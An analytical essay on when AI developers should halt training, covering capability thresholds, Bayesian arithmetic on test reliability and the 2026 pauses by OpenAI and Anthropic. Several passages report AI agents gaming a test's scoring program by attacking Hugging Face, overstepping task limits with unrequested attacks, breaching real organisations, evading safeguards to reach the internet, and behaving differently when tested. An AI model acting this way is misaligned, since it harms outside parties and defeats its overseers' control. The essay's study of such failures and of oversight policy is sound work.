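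Suppose a developer decides that a model will be dangerous once it can carry out cyberattacks that would take a human expert 20 hours. It tests the model every two months and stops the run if the score reaches an alarm level. A model whose ability doubled every 4.7 months, as in AISI's estimate of February 2026, would gain about 34 per cent between tests, so the alarm level can be no higher than 15 hours. Testers may also miss some of what the model can do. If better prompts and tools would raise the model's score by half, the developer should set the alarm at about 10 hours.

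A margin that was once wide enough can become too narrow if progress speeds up. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If ability at cyberattacks also grew twice as fast, the alarm in this example would have to go off at about 7 hours.

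### The case for waiting for evidence

Politicians, investors and academics have asked for AI policy to rest on evidence of harm. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), who criticize the idea, collect several examples in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Such policy would include a ban on frontier training but not a duty to report accidents.

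The main attraction of the evidence rule is that training stops in response to an observed hazard, which gives the developer a specific problem to study and fix.

Outsiders can also check whether a developer keeps to the rule, if the developer publishes its thresholds and results. A company that promised to stop at 10 hours and continues at 12 has clearly broken its promise. The rule stops far fewer safe models than a general ban would, but the number of dangerous models it lets through depends on the test.

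### What a clean test is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 15 per cent chance of being dangerous and that a test raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of safe models. Let d be the chance that the model is dangerous, s the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and f the share of safe models that set it off. Bayes' rule gives the risk that remains after a clean result:

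P(dangerous | no warning) = d(1 − s) / [d(1 − s) + (1 − d)(1 − f)]

Suppose a model has a 15 per cent chance of being dangerous before testing, and the test wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe models. If the test catches 60 per cent of dangerous models, the chance that a model that passes is dangerous is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.8075), or 6.9 per cent. If the test catches only 10 per cent, the chance is still 14.3 per cent, so the developer has learned almost nothing from the pass.

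Neither test has produced a warning sign, so a developer that strictly followed the evidence rule would train the model in both cases. With the payoffs used earlier, though, training is worthwhile only if the risk is below 10 per cent, and only the clean result from the better test brings it below that level.

The table compares four policies on 100 such models. The payoffs are still +100 for training a benign model, −1,000 for a catastrophe and −10 for a halt.

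| Policy | Dangerous models trained | Safe models stopped | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train every model | 15 | 0 | −65 |
| Train unless the 10% test gives a warning | 13 or 14 | About 4 | −55 |
| Train unless the 60% test gives a warning | 6 | About 4 | +19 |
| Halt every model | 0 | 85 | −10 |

The evidence rule beats both training everything and halting everything if the developer has the better test, but with the weaker test it would do better to halt every time. A test has to catch at least 40 per cent of dangerous models to bring a 15 per cent risk below 10 per cent. If the risk before testing were 30 per cent, the test would have to catch at least 75 per cent. A developer that is very unsure of the initial risk is therefore also unsure how good its test must be.

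Nobody has a collection of dangerous models to try a test on, so it is difficult to find out how many the test would catch. A developer could train small models to conceal a harmless ability and count how often its testers find it. This would help, but a large model might conceal an ability in ways the small ones did not.

Combining tests helps if they fail for different reasons. Two independent tests that each catch 60 per cent of dangerous models will together catch 84 per cent, and if neither finds a danger, the risk falls to about 3 per cent. However, using both produces nearly twice as many false alarms as using one. If the second test misses the same dangerous models as the first, it doesn't improve detection and gives the developer unjustified confidence.

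### When tests cannot rule a danger out

A developer can protect itself against weak tests by adopting the "cannot rule out" standard. Under that standard, a clean result from the 10 per cent test in the example would lead to a halt, because the risk would still be above the limit.

OpenAI applied this standard to GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of 2026. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company classed the model as Critical on 1 September. Two days later, OpenAI began giving selected customers access, but it reserved the most powerful cyber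 tools for a small group of testers.

OpenAI's strictest threshold therefore led to tighter controls and a restricted release, but the "cannot rule out" finding did not stop training. Continuing work on the model under those restrictions can be sensible if the controls work.

AISI later measured what the company had been worried about. It tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. The model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The filters would presumably have prevented some of these attacks, so the figures do not measure the risk from the version that customers use.

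The standard is hard to apply once models can complete every task in a test, as they nearly can with AISI's cybersecurity tasks, because the test can no longer show that a model is safe. A strict developer would then have to stop work on every more capable model, much as the unpredictability rule requires. The developer could resume once somebody had written harder tests, which is easier than learning to forecast abilities.

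### Signs that come too late

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people should not expect a clear signal before the arrival of AI as capable as humans. He cited a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where people were filling in forms. Three quarters of those who were alone reported it, but only a tenth did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks that a fire alarm helps mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, and he expected no event to do the same for AI. He predicted that people would see many signs that such AI was coming, take their cue from one another, and carry on.

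Even the people closest to a discovery can misjudge how near it is. Yudkowsky's examples include Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years, and flew two years later.

A company can try to create the missing alarm by setting a threshold in advance. If managers agree beforehand what they will do when a model reaches a certain score, they will have less to argue about when it does. This should work fairly well for abilities that grow steadily and that somebody has thought to test. It will not help with an ability that goes from harmless to dangerous between two tests, or one that only appears when people combine the model with new tools.

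The *International AI Safety Report* describes a similar problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, on limited evidence, their measures may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may happen first. The dilemma is worst for measures that are expensive and hard to reverse. Governments risk little by requiring companies to run tests and report accidents, and they can do so long before they know enough to justify a halt.

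### Evidence from interested parties

Some models may behave better when they can tell they are being tested, so a clean test result may not hold in ordinary use. The people who run the tests can also distort the evidence.

Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, that sometimes threatened users. The company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, which other developers could have learned from. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. It is simple to check whether a model insults a group of people, but much harder to find out how years of use affect a society.

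Unprecedented dangers are also easy to dismiss. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say those successes contributed to the neglect of safety warnings. Like a run of harmless inventions, nine safe flights are weak evidence of safety, since a shuttle with a one in ten chance of disaster on each launch would have a 39 per cent chance of surviving all nine.

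The companies that regulation would affect also pay for much of the research. Casper and colleagues compare AI with tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, where industries delayed regulation by insisting that the science was unsettled. They point out that five of the 17 people who signed Bommasani's article had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose. Conflicts of interest are a good reason to ask who will decide when the evidence is sufficient, though they don't make an argument wrong.

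Bommasani and his co-authors propose making evidence easier to get. They list 15 goals for regulation that would help governments and researchers identify and study the risks of AI, and they think it counterproductive to postpone transparency rules for lack of evidence. This is a strong argument against waiting for proof before requiring tests. It gives much less support to a halt, because they could still say that a halt needs better evidence than a reporting rule does.

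Developers can also change their own thresholds. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026 by rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. There is a case for the change, since a company that stops alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead. But the old promise was meant for situations in which stopping would put the company at a disadvantage.

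Some revisions are necessary because tests go out of date and researchers discover new dangers. The obvious safeguard is to have someone other than the developer approve them. Amodei writes that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't name an observation that would convince him, and Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why the company would notice in time.

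### The halts of 2026

Two companies halted some of their AI training in 2026, mostly after accidents. When METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face in August, it found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

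OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended outside tests of its models' cyber abilities and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning tasks.

In September OpenAI stopped again. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, linked the pause to an internal model that had got round its security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI later said that stopping had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

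On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's next halt, a postponement of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, gives his main reasons as the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment". Amodei said that no security incident had prompted this halt.

The last column of the table uses the five grades of evidence, which run from a conceivable outcome (1) to actual harm or a near miss (5).

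| Halt | Date in 2026 | Stated ground | What stopped | Condition for resuming | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | Announced 18 August | The attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks for the first; more evidence of alignment for the second | 5 |
| OpenAI's decision on Astra | 7 August | Tests could not rule out Critical cyber ability | Internal work on Astra without the new controls | Meeting the new controls | 3 |
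| OpenAI's September pause | By 25 September | A model reached the internet without permission | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards | 5 |
| Anthropic's delay | Announced 30 November | Better security and alignment, with no incident | Pretraining of its next model | Satisfactory progress on safety by January 2027 | 2 |

Anthropic's delay gets a 2 because the company could describe what might go wrong: thieves might steal the weights, or the model might pursue goals its developers did not intend. Nobody could test the new model because it did not exist. A less strict reader could give the delay a higher grade because Anthropic's earlier models had attacked real organisations.

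The delay is the best recent example of a developer stopping without a warning sign, but it does not follow the unpredictability rule. Anthropic did not say it had failed to forecast the model's abilities, and it does not need a forecast to resume. The same is true of OpenAI's halts. The conditions in all four cases concerned alignment, security or control, which a developer can improve without making its next model more predictable.

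OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks. That decision fits the evidence rule well, although OpenAI had already trained the model and stopped only its release. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic likewise held back the general release of new advanced models.

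### A delay that outsiders cannot check

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post by Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the run begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. In a filing on 26 October, ahead of its stock market listing, the company had already told investors that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. Tech Trenches concludes that the delay is probably real, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, but that outsiders still have only the company's word for the dates.

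How much the delay hurts Anthropic is just as hard to judge. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The share price is little help in judging the harm. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, ABC News reports, so investors evidently did not see a disaster, but a major index was adding the shares that day and index funds had to buy them.

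If a company halts training because of a test result, outsiders can ask to see that result. Without such a trigger, they cannot tell whether the delay was a precaution or a schedule change the company would have made anyway, which makes it harder to learn from.

Independent evaluators inside the company could settle such questions by examining its plans and chip use. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not fully delivered it, partly to protect trade secrets. In METR's review of Anthropic, for example, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to Tech Trenches.

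### Accidents as warnings

OpenAI's two broadest pauses followed accidents, which suggests that accidents are more likely than test scores to make companies act. Accidents also reveal things that testers did not think to look for. METR found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, a motive that no threshold for cyber ability would have detected.

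A policy of waiting for accidents assumes that small ones will come before a catastrophe. Suppose both happen at random, and a dangerous technology causes k small accidents on average for every catastrophe. The chance that at least one small accident comes first is

k / (k + 1)

The chance that a small accident comes before the first catastrophe is 91 per cent if there are ten small accidents per catastrophe, and 50 per cent if there is one. Ordinary misuse is probably closer to the ten-to-one case, because unskilled criminals outnumber skilled ones. For a system that behaved well until nobody could stop it, the chance would be closer to 50 per cent, or lower.

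A warning is also useless unless people act on it, and they may fix only the fault that caused the accident. OpenAI restarted its largest run at the end of August, and within a month another of its models had escaped its limits by a different route. Repeated near misses can also make a danger look tolerable even as evidence of it accumulates. Before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals that later failed, but the shuttle had come back safely each time, and the damage began to seem normal.

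Accidents are still useful evidence once they have happened. A developer would be foolish to ignore the attack on Hugging Face because it had hoped to learn from tests instead. But it is a mistake to treat the absence of accidents as a reason to relax, or to postpone easy precautions until an accident occurs.

### Past false alarms

In 2019 OpenAI said GPT-2, a model far weaker than today's, was too dangerous to release in full. It later published the whole model, and nothing terrible happened. The blog Tech Trenches lists this in a series of AI company warnings that ends with the two essays of November 2026, and notes that each of this year's warnings came around the time of a product launch or funding round. The blog's author admits he cannot prove the timing was deliberate.

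The more often a test gives false alarms, the weaker a warning is as evidence of danger. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous and the test catches 60 per cent of dangerous models. If 5 per cent of safe models trigger a warning, a warning raises the estimated risk to about 20 per cent, and the developer should stop training. If experience shows that 30 per cent of safe models trigger one, the same warning raises the estimate to about 4 per cent, which is below the break-even point.

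But a poor record matters less when the danger was already considerable. A warning from the test with 30 per cent false alarms still raises an estimated risk of 15 per cent to 26 per cent. The GPT-2 warning also concerned a different model, so it is evidence of how readily OpenAI raised the alarm in 2019 but hardly any evidence of whether a system that can attack computer networks is safe.

The later warnings have not all been false. Anthropic called its Mythos model too dangerous for the public in April 2026, and AISI found that Mythos Preview substantially exceeded the trend in cyber ability. A warning may also look false because people heeded it. If a company keeps a dangerous model from the public and nobody gets hurt, critics can still say the model was never dangerous.

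### Thresholds in law

If developers cannot be trusted to set and keep their own thresholds, governments could set and enforce them instead. The law that Amodei proposed on 30 November would let the government block the training or use of models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted by ABC News. Developers could still train or use a model that passed a threshold if its safeguards had improved enough. Deutscher (2026) explains in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that companies would also have to assess the risks each time they started developing a model.

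The proposal leaves the thresholds to a government agency. An earlier framework from Anthropic was more specific about which companies the law should apply to. It would cover those that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic's compute threshold only helps determine which companies have to follow the rules, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training at a tenth of that size.

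A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress set a much higher bar for a halt than the November proposal, which requires only a measured ability and inadequate safeguards. Tech Trenches describes a leaked text under which only the Commerce Department could ask a court to stop a model. The department would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people dying or suffering serious injury. Those harms are much smaller than a catastrophe, but proving that the risk is imminent would take a great deal of evidence. A judge could hardly find that a half-trained model in a secure building posed an imminent risk, so the bill would have been of little use for stopping training.

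Amodei also wants a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a more capable model to improve future ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days, during which it may still use the model for safety research. The wait applies even without a warning sign, and it gives signs time to appear. Suppose a dangerous model takes 60 days on average to do something that reveals the danger, and may do so at any time. The probability that it does so is 21 per cent within 14 days and 78 per cent within 90 days. With the 15 per cent starting risk and 5 per cent false alarms, 14 days without a warning sign lower the risk to about 13 per cent, and 90 days without one lower it to 4 per cent. On these numbers, Anthropic's 14-day wait is too short to justify going on, but a wait of 60 or 90 days would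 be long enough.

Critics want stricter limits. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Such a ban would not depend on test results. Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's ideas but doubts that they would constrain companies much, because a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little.

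OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. OpenAI would have developers show that they have adequate safeguards before they go past each of a series of capability thresholds. To set the thresholds it suggests perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and it comes directly from the loss:

perplexity = e^L

A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, so the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among seven or eight equally likely ones. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI plans to publish its progress on this measure, although rivals could learn from it.

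Developers can forecast a model's loss, and thus its perplexity, before training, which they cannot do for the results of any cyberattack test. A company could therefore tell in advance that a planned run would cross a perplexity threshold and prepare its safeguards first. This would let an evidence rule apply before the run starts, when such a rule is usually hardest to use. But the loss reveals very little about particular abilities, so a dangerous skill might appear well before the model reaches the threshold. Companies would also have to measure perplexity on the same text and in the same way for their figures to be comparable.

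NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI would make the first threshold depend mainly on monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing and detect misbehaviour. The company says models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. If so, developers can catch a shrinking share of dangerous models while the models grow more dangerous, and a clean result is weaker evidence of safety each year. A requirement to stop when monitoring fails would address this directly, because a developer would have to halt once it could no longer rely on seeing warning signs, even if it had seen none.
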